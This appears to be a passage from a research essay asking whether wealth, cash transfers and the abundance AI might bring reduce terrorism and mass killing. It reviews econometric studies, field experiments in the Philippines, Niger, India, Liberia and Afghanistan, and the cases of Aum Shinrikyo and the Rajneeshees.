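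Even together, wealth and democracy have not always prevented terrorism. According to *Terrorism and Democracy*, rich democracies mostly escaped chronic terrorism between 1968 and 1997, but those that intervened militarily in or occupied other countries were frequent targets. *Development, discrimination, and domestic terrorism* found that highly developed countries generally had less domestic terrorism but remained vulnerable if they discriminated against minorities.

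### A peak at middle incomes

A straight-line equation can't detect a pattern in which terrorism first rises with income and then falls. Enders and colleagues had reasons to expect that pattern. In very poor countries, would-be terrorists lack money and skills. As incomes rise, they and their supporters can afford a longer campaign. Beyond some point, people have more to lose, the government can satisfy more of their demands, and the police are better equipped to stop attacks.

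The study counted attacks that killed or injured at least one person from 1970 to 2010, omitting 1993, for which the Global Terrorism Database has no data. In a model that pooled transnational attacks from the whole period and did not allow for a curve, a 10% rise in income was associated with about 3% more attacks. A flexible curve fitted the data better and gave a very different result.

From 1970 to 1992, domestic attacks were most common in countries with an income of about $1,762 per head, and transnational attacks in countries with about $4,316. From 1994 to 2010, the peak for transnational attacks fell to an income of between $800 and $1,000. In a separate database of transnational attacks, the peak fell further, from $5,633 to about $480. Domestic attacks also shifted towards poorer countries. In the later period, the richest 40% of countries suffered only about 10% of domestic attacks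 with casualties.

Enders and colleagues attribute the move mainly to a change in who was attacking. In the 1970s and 1980s, many terrorists were left-wing militants who lived in fairly rich countries and wanted to overthrow capitalism there. By the mid-1990s, religious fundamentalists and separatists, many of them in poorer countries, had become more important. Tighter security in rich countries after 2001 probably also pushed attacks towards poorer ones. When Enders and colleagues sorted attacks by the attackers' nationality, the peak again moved to much lower incomes, so the change was in where attackers came from as well as in which targets they chose.

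If the income at which terrorism peaks can fall by three quarters or more within a few decades, income alone does not determine how much terrorism a country has. A new ideology that appealed to well-off people could move the peak back to a higher income.

Jetter and colleagues tested the curve on smaller areas, using incomes and attacks in 1,527 regions of 75 countries from 1970 to 2014. Their main estimate compares each region only with itself at other times, so fixed features such as mountains, colonial history or a long-standing religious divide can't explain the result. Attacks increased with income up to about $12,800 per head and decreased after that. This figure isn't directly comparable with the peaks in the country study, because Jetter and colleagues adjusted incomes for local prices, which raises the measured incomes of poor places.

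By this estimate, a region with half or double the income at which attacks peak would have only about 9% fewer attacks than one at the peak. But attacks would more than triple as a region's income rose from $1,000 to $12,800, and would then fall by about 63% if its income rose another tenfold. Since 63% of the observations were below the peak, growth might well increase terrorism in much of the world before reducing it.

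In the study, Islamist, other religious, left-wing, right-wing and separatist attacks all rose and then fell with regional income, though religious attacks peaked at lower incomes ($5,400 to $5,800) than left-wing ($7,900) or right-wing ones ($9,300). Deaths followed the same pattern. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that great wealth goes with less terrorism. Still, a region's government, ethnic politics and inequality can also change as it gets richer, and the study could not fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of income.

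Better policing could also explain the fall in attacks at higher incomes, even if just as many people want to attack. Suppose that two countries each have 100 plots a year, and police stop 20 in the poorer country and 80 in the richer one. The poorer country then suffers 80 attacks and the richer one 20, although just as many people in each wanted to attack. Enders and colleagues attribute the fall to strong policing, opportunity cost and fewer grievances, among other reasons, but we can't tell from counts of attacks how much each contributes. If policing explains most of the fall, greater wealth may not reduce attacks by people who work alone.

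### Schooling and inequality

Richer societies educate more people, which is a possible concern given the militants' biographies. *Great Expectations and Hard Times* (Brockhoff, Krieger and Meierrieks, 2012) studied domestic terrorism in 133 countries from 1984 to 2007 and argued that the effect of education on terrorism depends on what educated people can do with their education.

Across all the countries, more primary schooling and higher literacy were associated with more terrorism, while university enrolment had no association with it. Brockhoff and colleagues then used a statistical procedure to divide the countries into two groups by income, growth, corruption, human rights, population growth and similar conditions. One group contained the rich democracies, some emerging economies and some wealthy oil states. The other contained all of sub-Saharan Africa and most of Latin America, Asia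 and the Middle East.

Primary schooling and literacy were again associated with more terrorism in the poorer group of countries, but not in the richer group, where higher university enrolment was associated with less. Brockhoff and colleagues argue that education gives people more to lose by turning to violence only if it leads to a decent job or a voice in politics. Without either, they argue, it makes people more aware of what they are missing and more useful to a terrorist organisation.

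The result for primary schools may partly reflect how many children a country has. The study measured enrolment relative to the whole population, so a country with many children will tend to have a high figure even if its schools are poor. The two groups of countries also differ in so many ways that nobody can say which condition makes education safe. If it is good government, an AI-rich society could keep the benefit, but if it is the supply of graduate jobs, the benefit might disappear along with those jobs, even if everyone lived comfortably.

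The estimated link between inequality and attacks depends heavily on the period. Enders and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). Before 1993, each extra point was associated with about 16% more domestic attacks. After 1993, inequality had no significant effect on either domestic or transnational attacks. They suggest this is because left-wing militants were fighting against inequality, while the religious and separatist groups that followed them were not. The earlier estimate covers only 71 countries, fewer than half of those in the study, because the rest had no inequality data. Abadie found no significant link between inequality and the 2003–04 ratings he used.

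Narrowing income gaps may therefore work best at deterring people who are motivated by inequality. Such deterrence could become important again if AI made a few owners extremely rich and a movement formed against them, but narrower gaps offer little protection against someone with a religious or purely destructive motive.

How governments distribute money may also matter. Brockhoff and colleagues cite studies by Burgoon and others that link terrorism to ineffective redistribution and to people's exclusion from the economy. However, a government that runs a good welfare system is usually competent in other ways, so a country that sent out AI-funded cheques but had corrupt courts and brutal police would not necessarily have less terrorism.

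### Unemployment and the skill of attackers

Politics, religion and history differ less between districts of one small territory than between countries. *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) therefore compares Palestinian districts to test Bueno de Mesquita's prediction that terrorist groups can recruit more capable people in hard times. It uses records of 157 Palestinian suicide attackers from 2000 to 2006, including those Israeli security forces caught or killed before they could complete an attack, and relates each attacker's characteristics to economic conditions in his or her home district three months earlier.

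When unemployment in a district rose by one percentage point, the chance that the next attacker from that district had some higher education rose by about 1.4 points. The chance that the attacker had previous militant experience rose by 0.8 points, and the chance that the attacker was over 20 rose by 0.6 points. These are large effects, given that only about a fifth of all attackers had any higher education. Higher unemployment was also associated with attacks on larger cities.

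But unemployment did not change the number of attacks, and it had no consistent effect on the number of people killed and injured. Benmelech and colleagues think casualties may depend too much on chance for a pattern to show in so few cases. Because a crackdown after one attack could both raise unemployment and provoke the next attack, they controlled for Palestinian deaths caused by Israeli forces and, in some versions of the analysis, for curfews.

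Counting only the number of attacks would have made the economy seem irrelevant and hidden the change in attackers' skill, which may matter most for attacks that require great skill.

Groups that supplied their members with services unavailable elsewhere became more able to carry out attacks when the economy was bad, as Berman and Laitin's club model predicts, but other groups did not. Benmelech and colleagues therefore warned donors to look closely at the politics of any local organisation that would distribute their aid.

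### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

Past attacks with CBRN weapons are the closest historical precedent for catastrophic misuse, but there are few of them. START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, counts over 200 uses of CBRN materials by terrorists. Most caused few casualties, and only a handful caused many. Chemical attacks were the most common. The attackers held a wide variety of beliefs.

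The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) cites a count of 292 chemical incidents worldwide from 1970 to 2015, about six a year. Between 1990 and 2020, such incidents occurred in a wide range of countries, both rich and poor.

In *CBRN Attack Perpetrators* (2007), Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler found that income per head did not explain the use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by nationalist and separatist groups, or by fundamentalists and cults. This doesn't support the idea that prosperity prevents such attacks, but it isn't good evidence against it either, because wealth also provides greater means to attack, which could hide any deterrent effect.

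Even a clear relationship between income and attacks would mostly describe small chemical incidents, because these make up most of the data. Unless researchers weight incidents differently, a poisoning that injures one person counts as much in a regression as an attack that injures thousands. If they study only mass-casualty attacks, they have too few cases to separate the effect of income from the effects of other factors.

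### Foreign fighters from rich countries

Counts of foreign fighters record where the fighters came from, so they don't confuse attackers' home countries with the countries they attack. *What Explains the Flow of Foreign Fighters to ISIS?* (Benmelech and Klor, 2018) used estimates from the Soufan Group, a security consultancy, of how many people had left each country to join the Islamic State by December 2015. About 30,000 people from at least 85 countries had joined by then.

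| Country | Fighters | Per million residents | Per million Muslim residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 6,000 | 546 | 547 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,500 | 81 | 83 |
| France | 1,700 | 26 | 342 |
| Indonesia | 700 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Belgium | 470 | 42 | 699 |
| Finland | 70 | 13 | 1,591 |
| Kuwait | 70 | 18 | 21 |
| Pakistan | 70 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Qatar | 10 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

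Richer countries sent more fighters to the Islamic State, after adjusting for total and Muslim population. Among countries where Muslims were less than a third of the population, 10% higher income per person was associated with about 5% more fighters. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Sweden, with fewer than 1.4 million Muslim residents in total, sent over 900 people, while India, Indonesia and Pakistan, with more than 560 million, sent 793. Inequality had no clear effect. Higher unemployment was associated with more fighters only in countries with large Muslim populations, which is broadly consistent with evidence from the Islamic State's personnel files on recruits from countries near Syria.

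This is the opposite of what a simple opportunity-cost model predicts, but several things weaken the result. Finland ranks first because of 70 people from a Muslim population of only about 44,000. Some of the estimates were also wrong. France had sent slightly more than 1,000 people, not 1,700, and Tunisia later lowered its figure. When Benmelech and Klor compared countries within continents, including only those that had sent at least one fighter, income per head no longer had a statistically significant effect, although a broader index of income, health and education still did.

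A country's average income is also weak evidence about the circumstances of the fighters who left it. Benmelech and Klor think that Muslim immigrants find it harder to fit into rich countries where most people share one ethnic background, and that discrimination drives a few of them to extremism. They cite Philip Verwimp, who studied 14 European Union countries and found that more fighters came from those with a wider employment gap between immigrants and natives. If that explanation is right, relative deprivation would describe the fighters from Belgium better than contentment would.

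Wealth may also have made the journey easier. A Belgian could afford a flight and had a passport that got him into Turkey, while a poor villager in Pakistan might have lacked both the money and the passport. In that case the figures reflect who could travel rather than who wanted to. The pattern also doesn't hold for every conflict. Krueger studied foreign fighters captured in Iraq in 2005 and found no relationship between a country's income and the number of fighters who came from it, but more came from countries with fewer civil liberties.

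### The Gulf oil states

The oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf are probably the closest existing approximation to abundance without work. Oil and gas revenue pays for free health care and schooling, subsidies, and government jobs for many citizens, while foreign workers do much of the other labour. If material comfort were enough to prevent violent extremism, these countries should have produced very little of it.

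The rich Gulf states differ greatly in how many of their residents joined the Islamic State. Relative to population, Saudi Arabia had nearly 50 times as many recruits as the United Arab Emirates. The numbers for Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates are unofficial, and all of these rates count foreign residents in the population, although they do not share fully in the oil wealth. Foreigners make up about a third of the population in Saudi Arabia and close to nine tenths in Qatar and the Emirates. If every recruit was a citizen, the rates would be about 120 per million citizens in Saudi Arabia, 45 in Qatar and 17 in the Emirates. The Saudi rate would then be about seven times that of the Emirates, and Qatar's would be close to Belgium's rate for its whole population.

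These numbers can't settle whether still greater wealth would have kept more Saudis at home. Saudi Arabia is less rich per citizen than Qatar or the Emirates, but the comparison covers only three or four countries, which also differ in how closely the state watches its citizens, what clerics and schools teach, and how much young men hear about wars in which other Muslims are suffering. Saudi Arabia is also far larger, so a recruiter there had many more existing networks of veterans and sympathisers to draw on.

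The low numbers in the Emirates and Qatar could be due to state control rather than comfort. Both are authoritarian states with the money to monitor a small citizenry closely, and Abadie's results suggest that strict control can hold terrorism down by itself. The Saudi figures are more informative, because thousands of people left a country with generous public support to join a violent movement abroad. Those who went to Syria were not seeking what oil money had already given their families.

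That evidence is about people who joined an insurgent army, many of whom may have expected to fight soldiers rather than kill civilians on a large scale. The Gulf is also an imperfect model of abundance, even for citizens. Some citizens are unemployed or in debt, ruling families hold political power, and status still depends heavily on birth and connections. But an economy run by AI could easily have those features too, if a few people owned the systems and everyone else lived on what they chose to share.

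No country has yet had the level of abundance that AI might bring. The richest region in Jetter and colleagues' data produced about $166,000 per head, but oil wells or bank headquarters can make a region's output per head very high without making most residents rich. If their curve held at higher incomes, raising income from $50,000 to $500,000 would cut terrorist attacks by nearly 90%. But $500,000 is well above anything they observed, and extending the curve that far means assuming that policing, politics and the reasons people turn to violence would keep changing with income as they did between 1970 and 2014.

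## Experiments with cash, jobs and sudden wealth

Rich and poor regions differ in their police, politics and history as well as their incomes, and militants differ from their neighbours in more than schooling. These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of income or schooling on violence. Giving out money by lottery removes most of this problem, because winners and losers are alike on average beforehand, so a later difference in violence between them is probably due to the money. A cut-off in a government formula allows a similar comparison, since districts just poor enough to qualify for a programme closely resemble those that just miss out.

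### Two aid programmes in the Philippines

The Philippine government pays poor families to keep their children in school, have them vaccinated and attend check-ups during pregnancy. In 2009 the World Bank ran an experiment with the programme in 130 villages. A randomly chosen half of the villages began receiving money that year, and the others waited until 2011. About half of all households qualified, and each of these got between $200 and $370 a year, at most 23% of the national poverty line.

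Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, used army reports to count clashes and other incidents in these villages. The New People's Army, a communist insurgency, was involved in 72% of the incidents. In 2009 and 2010, villages that received money averaged about 0.10 to 0.12 fewer incidents a year than villages still waiting, or seven or eight fewer a year across all 65. This is a big reduction given that the villages averaged only about 0.1 incidents a year before the programme, although violence had been rising since 2007.

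The army also rated rebel influence as lower in the villages that received money. This matters because a village can also be quiet when rebels fully control it and have nobody there to fight. Crost and colleagues concluded that the programme had weakened the rebels, either because residents had more to lose by joining them or because they gave the army more information. An official described wives in one province pressing their husbands to hand in their guns, for fear that the guns would suggest rebel ties and the family would lose its payments.

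The effect seemed to halve in the second year, though that change could be due to chance. Incidents had also risen faster in the treated villages just before the payments began, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The version published in 2016, *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence*, made more cautious claims than the working paper. It reported a substantial fall in the first nine months but could not rule out that the rebels had moved to villages without payments.

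The same government department ran another aid programme in similar regions, with the opposite result. It paid for roads, schools and clinics that residents chose at public meetings. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify with those slightly too well off. Eligible municipalities suffered many more casualties, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects. A Stanford University summary (CISAC, *Felter*) put the rise in insurgent attacks at 110% to 185%. If the effect were the same across the country, it would mean 550 to 930 extra casualties over three years.

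APARC's *Anti-Poverty Program Reduces Violence in Civil Conflicts* attributes the contrast to how the aid arrived. Rebels could attack a public meeting or a half-built clinic, but they could not easily tell when money would reach a family's bank account.

### Monthly payments in Niger

Niger's government gave poor households about $16 a month for two years, with no conditions attached. The payments were worth about 11% of what these households consumed, and usually went to the wife of the household head. Officials chose the participating villages in each district by public lottery. In *Cash and Conflict*, Premand and Rohner (2023) used these lotteries to compare 1,190 villages that received payments between 2012 and 2019 with about 2,700 that did not.

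Their main measure was whether, in a given year, a village was the one nearest a severe conflict event, such as an armed attack. Payments raised the chance of this by 0.63 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Villages received money for about 2,300 village-years in total, so the estimate, taken at face value, implies about 15 additional cases over the whole programme. Premand and Rohner reported the same figure when they published the study in 2024.

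The increase came mainly from foreign armed groups such as Boko Haram, a jihadist organisation based in neighbouring Nigeria. Terrorism events involving foreign groups rose by 0.34 points, while those involving domestic groups barely changed. The effect appeared in the second year of payments and was gone in the two years after they stopped. It was concentrated after 2015, when jihadists became much more active in Niger.

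These attackers had received no money, so the experiment couldn't test whether money would have made them less violent. The experiment provides little evidence that the recipients became more violent. In a survey of 3,500 households during the programme's early years, payments did not change reported conflict within villages or with nearby communities. But that survey took place before the jihadist surge and covered too few villages to detect a change in rare events.

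The main result also depends on the source of the conflict data. Premand and Rohner used a very large database compiled from news and charity reports. When they used a smaller database with stricter coverage, the estimate was still positive but much closer to zero, and chance could easily explain it. A prominent government programme might also draw more reporters to a village, making attacks there more likely to be recorded.

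Premand and Rohner calculated that a severe event would have to do at least 59 times as much harm as the payments did good to cancel out the benefits. That is a reasonable case for continuing the payments when the risk is village raids, but it would be much less reassuring for catastrophic misuse, because a single additional event could kill more people than a programme reaches.

### India's employment guarantee

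India's rural employment scheme is far larger than either cash programme. The law entitles every rural household to 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage, and about 70% of the population lives in rural households. The government introduced the scheme in 200 districts in February 2006, in 130 more in April 2007 and in the remaining rural districts in April 2008, generally starting with the poorest. Many of the early districts were also strongholds of the Naxalites, Maoist insurgents who want to overthrow the Indian state, and officials hoped the scheme would weaken them.

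Khanna and Zimmermann (2015), in *Guns and Butter?*, compared districts on either side of the poverty cut-offs that determined when the scheme arrived. They found more violence where it arrived earlier, with about 914 additional deaths in 368 additional incidents over the following year. The police started more of the fighting, and most of the additional casualties were insurgents, while few were police officers. They also found some evidence that insurgents attacked more civilians.

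Khanna and Zimmermann favor the explanation that the scheme led villagers to tell the police more about the insurgents. The police then launched more raids, and the insurgents punished suspected informers. Wages cannot explain much of the early change, because officials in many places rationed jobs and underpaid workers, so most households gained little at first. The promise of future help may have mattered more. Khanna and Zimmermann could not rule out that publicity around the scheme pushed local police to work harder.

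Over a longer period, however, other researchers using reports from the local-language press found that the scheme greatly reduced Maoist violence, mostly in districts whose governments were already able to run it properly. The economist Thiemo Fetzer, whose work Premand and Rohner cite, found that the scheme broke the link between bad harvests and violence. Before it began, a failed harvest left farm workers without wages, and fighting increased. Once it began, they could fall back on public work. A dependable minimum income may therefore prevent violence even if it doesn't make anyone much richer.

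### Why attacks can rise while recruitment falls

The number of attacks is a poor measure of how many people want to fight. Suppose 100 local fighters carry out 20 attacks a year. An aid programme gives some of them a better option, and 30 leave. At the same rate, the other 70 would carry out 14 attacks a year, but the programme also draws 10 attacks on clinics and aid convoys, some by outsiders. Attacks rise to 24 a year even though the local armed group has shrunk by 30%.

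The best direct evidence that money reduces recruitment comes from Liberia. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied a programme that offered farming training, tools and supplies to men at high risk of violence, many of them former fighters. The men spent about a fifth less time on illegal work such as unlicensed mining and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries when war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. Men who were still expecting a cash payment cut back the most. Training without supplies or cash seemed to do little.

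That result is close to what the opportunity-cost model predicts, since a person waiting for a payment has something to lose by leaving. It also favours a regular income over a single gift. A universal income that people forfeited by going to prison or joining an armed group would give them a continuing reason to stay out of both, which a gift would not do once it was spent.

Money attracts attacks partly because armed groups can take it. Food aid is especially exposed because someone has to drive it to recipients. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, cited by Crost and colleagues, found that American food aid increased conflict in recipient countries. Cash that officials hand out in person is somewhat exposed too, and Niger's programme paid in cash while the Philippine one mostly used bank accounts. But Premand and Rohner had no direct evidence that armed groups in Niger were after the money.

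An armed group may also attack a programme because it works. Rebels who depend on villagers to feed them and not inform on them lose that help if the government starts to look competent. In the Philippines, the communist rebels denounced the infrastructure programme as "counterrevolutionary and anti-development", according to CISAC, and the fighting peaked before construction began, when they still had a chance to stop it. Boko Haram's attacks on schools and health posts in Niger fit the same explanation.

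Neither motive applies much to a person planning mass murder alone, who isn't trying to hold territory or tax villagers. The motive for sabotage could still apply to small groups that hate the system that supplies everyone's comfort, because its success might give them a reason to attack it.

### Cash and training in Kandahar

Counts of attacks don't measure what recipients think. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) tested job training and cash on 2,597 poor young people in Kandahar, an Afghan city where the Taliban had strong support. Over a third of the participants were women, their average age was 20, and only 28% had work. The study offered a random half of them three or six months of training in trades such as tailoring and phone repair. It was also meant to give half of all participants $75, about four months' pay for an unskilled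 labourer, but because of clerical errors only 1,168 could enter the draw for it.

To avoid asking directly about support for the Taliban, Lyall and colleagues gave each participant a spinner that the interviewer could not see. It told them to say "yes" one time in six, "no" one time in six, and the truth otherwise. No single answer reveals anything, but the average does, because

*share who say yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share*

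If 30% of respondents say they would shelter a Taliban fighter, for example, the true share is about 20%. The researchers combined four such questions about helping the Taliban and compared the result with answers to five questions about helping the government. They also ran an endorsement experiment like the one in Pakistan.

Two weeks after the payment, people who had been given cash were 9.6 percentage points less willing to help the Taliban, relative to the government, than those who had not. Eight months later, that difference had disappeared, and people who had received cash but no training were 10.8 points more willing to help the Taliban, with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 20.2 points). This group was also more likely to say that violence against an unfair state was justified.

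Cash worked better for people who had also been trained. Its effect on support for the Taliban was 16.7 points lower among them than among the untrained. By subtraction, cash appears to have reduced trained participants' relative willingness to help the Taliban by only about six points. Training without cash did not change support for either side, although it slightly raised participants' chance of having earned money in the past month.

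Prosperity can't explain these results, because the cash left people no richer. Nearly half of the recipients spent most of it on rent and housing, very few invested it in a business, and it had run out well before the last survey. Lyall and colleagues think people were judging the government by its behaviour, and that one payment looked like a gesture, while a payment on top of months of training, with officials visiting the classes, looked like commitment. They call this explanation speculative and had not set it out in their original plan.

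A third of the participants did not take the final survey, and for safety the researchers never asked whether anyone belonged to the Taliban or had attacked people. Even so, the results give reason for caution about one-off payments. A person who gets a windfall, spends it on rent and ends up where they started may feel worse than before, much as Gurr's theory of disappointed expectations would predict.

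### Therapy for men who lived by crime

Better care might make people more peaceful even if a little money does not reliably do so. The most useful test is *Reducing Crime and Violence* (2017), for which Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan recruited 999 men in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Many of the men lived by stealing or selling drugs. One lottery offered half of them eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought and behaviour. A separate lottery offered half of them $200, so about a quarter were offered both and about a quarter neither.

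The men had non-medical therapy in small groups several times a week, under leaders who had often lived on the street or fought in the civil wars themselves. The men practised controlling their anger and planning ahead. They also practised living as ordinary members of society, for instance by getting a haircut, putting on clean clothes and going into a bank.

Over the first few weeks, therapy alone and cash alone each reduced crime and violence, but a year later these effects had mostly faded. Men who had received therapy followed by cash were still committing far fewer crimes. These results rely on the men's own accounts, and some men may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, other researchers spent several days getting to know a random subset of the men, and found little sign that those who had received therapy were hiding more than the rest.

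Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) followed up with the same men a decade after the programme in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*. Theft, robbery and drug selling were down by about half among those who had received both therapy and cash. Therapy alone also seemed to have helped, but the effect was smaller and less certain. The men at the highest risk of offending at the start changed the most.

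The grants raised the men's earnings for only a few months, so higher income probably does not explain a change that lasted ten years. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the money gave the men time to practise their new way of living before they needed to steal again. Their results are better evidence for the benefits of abundant care than of abundant goods, although the care worked best when combined with money. Lyall and colleagues cite the 2017 study when they recommend that programmes provide skills and money together.

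Such therapy might not reach people who want to kill on a large scale. The men in Monrovia had agreed to take part, and many were tired of a dangerous life. Much of their crime was impulsive, and the therapy tried to teach them patience and planning, which a difficult attack requires.

The therapy's work on identity is the part that might carry over. A man who comes to see himself as a respectable neighbour has found another way to matter, which Kruglanski's theory implies should make violence less attractive. AI could make talking therapy very cheap, but it is unclear how much of the effect in Monrovia depended on leaders who had left the same life themselves.

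### Lottery winners and Alaska's dividend

All of these experiments involved poor people, but abundance would also enrich people who are already comfortable. Lotteries in rich countries show how sudden wealth affects them. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) linked the records of four Swedish lotteries to criminal convictions in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*. They knew which players had the same chance of winning, so they could treat the size of each prize as random among those players.

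Winning the lottery was estimated to increase Swedes' risk of conviction slightly, but the effect was small enough to be chance. Swedes with higher incomes have fewer convictions, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out a reduction from winning even a fifth as large as that difference would suggest. Most of the difference must therefore have other causes, such as upbringing, health or temperament. The winners' children were also no less likely to offend, though that estimate is less certain.

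This result is a problem for both the opportunity-cost model and the theory of relative deprivation, because winners had more to lose and had moved up relative to other people, yet their convictions did not measurably fall. However, lottery players tend to be middle-aged or older, and few people that age commit crimes, whatever their income. Sweden's welfare state had also protected them from destitution before they won. The study therefore provides much better evidence about the effects of making comfortable people rich than about the effects of ending poverty.

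Results from poorer countries are mixed. Brazil's Bolsa Família pays poor families under conditions similar to those of the Philippine programme, and a study cited by Crost and colleagues found a fall in crime, mainly robberies and drug offences. A public works programme in Côte d'Ivoire had no effect on criminal behaviour, according to research cited by Premand and Rohner.

Alaska's dividend is the closest of these cases to a universal income. Every autumn the state pays nearly all residents an equal share of the returns on its oil fund, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 each. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020), in *Universal Cash and Crime*, used daily police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, to measure changes in crime around the payment date. Incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by 14% the day after the payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property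 crime fell by 8%. Violent crime did not change, and the effect on crime over a year was small.

The pattern makes sense if people who are short of money steal less when they have some, and if some of them spend it on drink and drugs. It doesn't suggest that a modest payment to everyone reduces violence. But the study compares the weeks around the payment with other times of year, so it can't detect a slower change, such as young Alaskans growing up less desperate because of the yearly dividend. Detecting that would require comparing Alaska with a very similar place that has no dividend.

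### From small transfers to abundance

The sums in these studies are tiny compared with what AI leaders have in mind. In the simple formula used earlier, two years of payments worth 11% of income add about 0.2 to a person's opportunity cost, while a permanent tenfold rise in income adds more than 400 times as much. A weak result from Niger or Kandahar is therefore little evidence of what a tenfold rise would do. Large Swedish prizes come closer, but the winners still lived among neighbours, employers and politicians whose circumstances had not changed.

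A gift to some people also differs from growth for everyone. A lottery winner can buy a better house than the neighbours have, but growth that enriches the whole street leaves each family's rank unchanged. If rank is what matters, experiments will overstate the effect of general abundance. They could also understate it, because national growth pays for better schools, courts and police, and may calm a whole town in a way that helping one household cannot.

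These results may also not extend to people who want to kill thousands of strangers, who are much rarer than the insurgents and offenders studied and may respond to different things. Most insurgents in the Philippines or India were fighting a government for control of territory, and most offenders in Monrovia or Anchorage wanted money or drugs, or lost their temper. The Philippine payments might have kept a farm worker out of the New People's Army without affecting the kind of person who would release a pathogen.

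No experiment of a practical size could test such people directly. Premand and Rohner needed nearly 4,000 villages to detect a doubling in events that affected fewer than one village in 100 each year. Suppose that one person in a million attempts a mass killing each year, and that a government gives a large income to ten million people chosen by lottery and nothing to another ten million. Even if the money halved the number of attempts, the expected totals after a year would be five in the first group and ten in the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. The government would have to run the experiment for several years, and accept the deaths in both groups, before it could be confident that the money had worked.

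## Case histories of people who sought mass killing

Some people who wanted to kill thousands left records of what they wanted, owned and knew. These records are useful because studies of lottery winners can't show how money affects such people. We can use them to check whether these people complained of hardship and whether they had already given up a comfortable life. But they don't show how often comfort stopped others, because someone who might have poisoned a city but settled into a good job leaves no case history.

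### Aum Shinrikyo

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and sending thousands to hospital. The movement's founder, Shoko Asahara, grew up poor. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), he was one of seven children of a mat maker, attended schools for the blind and failed to get into Tokyo University. His pharmacy went bankrupt after police arrested him for selling unregulated medicines.

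The violence grew as Asahara became richer, which suggests that poverty did not cause it. Aum was worth less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) when Tokyo recognised it as a religion in August 1989, and more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) when it attacked the subway. The University of Pittsburgh gives a higher estimate of about $1.5 billion. In early 1989, members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and that November they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

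As Aum Shinrikyo grew richer, it also gained recognition as a religion, which brought tax breaks and near immunity from police investigation. U.S. Senate staff heard that this immunity made the group's leaders feel safe enough to kill, so we can't use this case to separate the effect of money from the effect of impunity.

Asahara's aims also changed. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would avert, then taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks an election defeat triggered the last step. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, spending millions of dollars. Asahara was confident of winning but received only about 1,700 of roughly 500,000 votes. Two months later, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*,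 he was teaching that mass destruction was needed to purify the world and punish wrongdoers. The timeline describes an early, failed biological attack as punishment for the voters.

This sequence fits Kruglanski's theory that humiliation can awaken a need to matter, and the defeated candidate already had a violent narrative and devoted followers. But the first murders came before the election, so the defeat at most hardened a group that was already killing. The subway attack also had a more practical purpose, to disrupt a police raid that the leaders expected.

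Aum's followers had little material reason to join. Japan was one of the world's richest countries, and Aum grew fastest around the peak of the country's property and stock market boom. Bleek writes that the group attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose and spirituality, and its publications attacked Western materialism. Some recruits had excellent prospects. Seiichi Endo, whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed as Aum's top biologist, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology before leading the group's biological work. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

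Much of what outsiders know about these people comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders, some of them on death row. The leaders' accounts are unusually close to the events, but after years in prison they may misremember their motives.

Aum had a billion dollars and carried out deadly chemical attacks. However, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that the group never built a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. Most of its scientists and engineers were young and inexperienced. In the earlier model's terms, wealth raised the chance of success, *s*, for attacks with a lower ability threshold, but Aum never reached the threshold for biological weapons. More money would have let Aum keep trying for longer, and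 nothing in the record suggests that it would have changed what Asahara wanted.

### A commune that wanted a county

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, also used poison because of an election. In 1981 they bought a 64,000-acre ranch in Oregon and started building a city. Local opponents blocked their attempt to incorporate it, so the commune's leaders tried to take control of the county government in the November 1984 election. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes how they brought in thousands of homeless people to register as voters and planned to make other residents too ill to vote.

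As a trial run, they poisoned restaurant customers in the county's largest city that autumn. At least 751 people fell ill, according to *Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, but none died.

The Rajneeshpuram commune was rich. Two thirds of its residents had four-year degrees, had previously pursued lucrative careers, or both, according to The Conversation's *I did research at Rajneeshpuram and here is what I learned*. Gizmodo put the commune's reported running costs at $2 million a month and the guru's collection of Rolls-Royces at 93. The leaders wanted two seats on the county commission, according to the Oregon History Project. Political control is a positional good, and a tenfold increase in everyone's wealth would not have created more seats.

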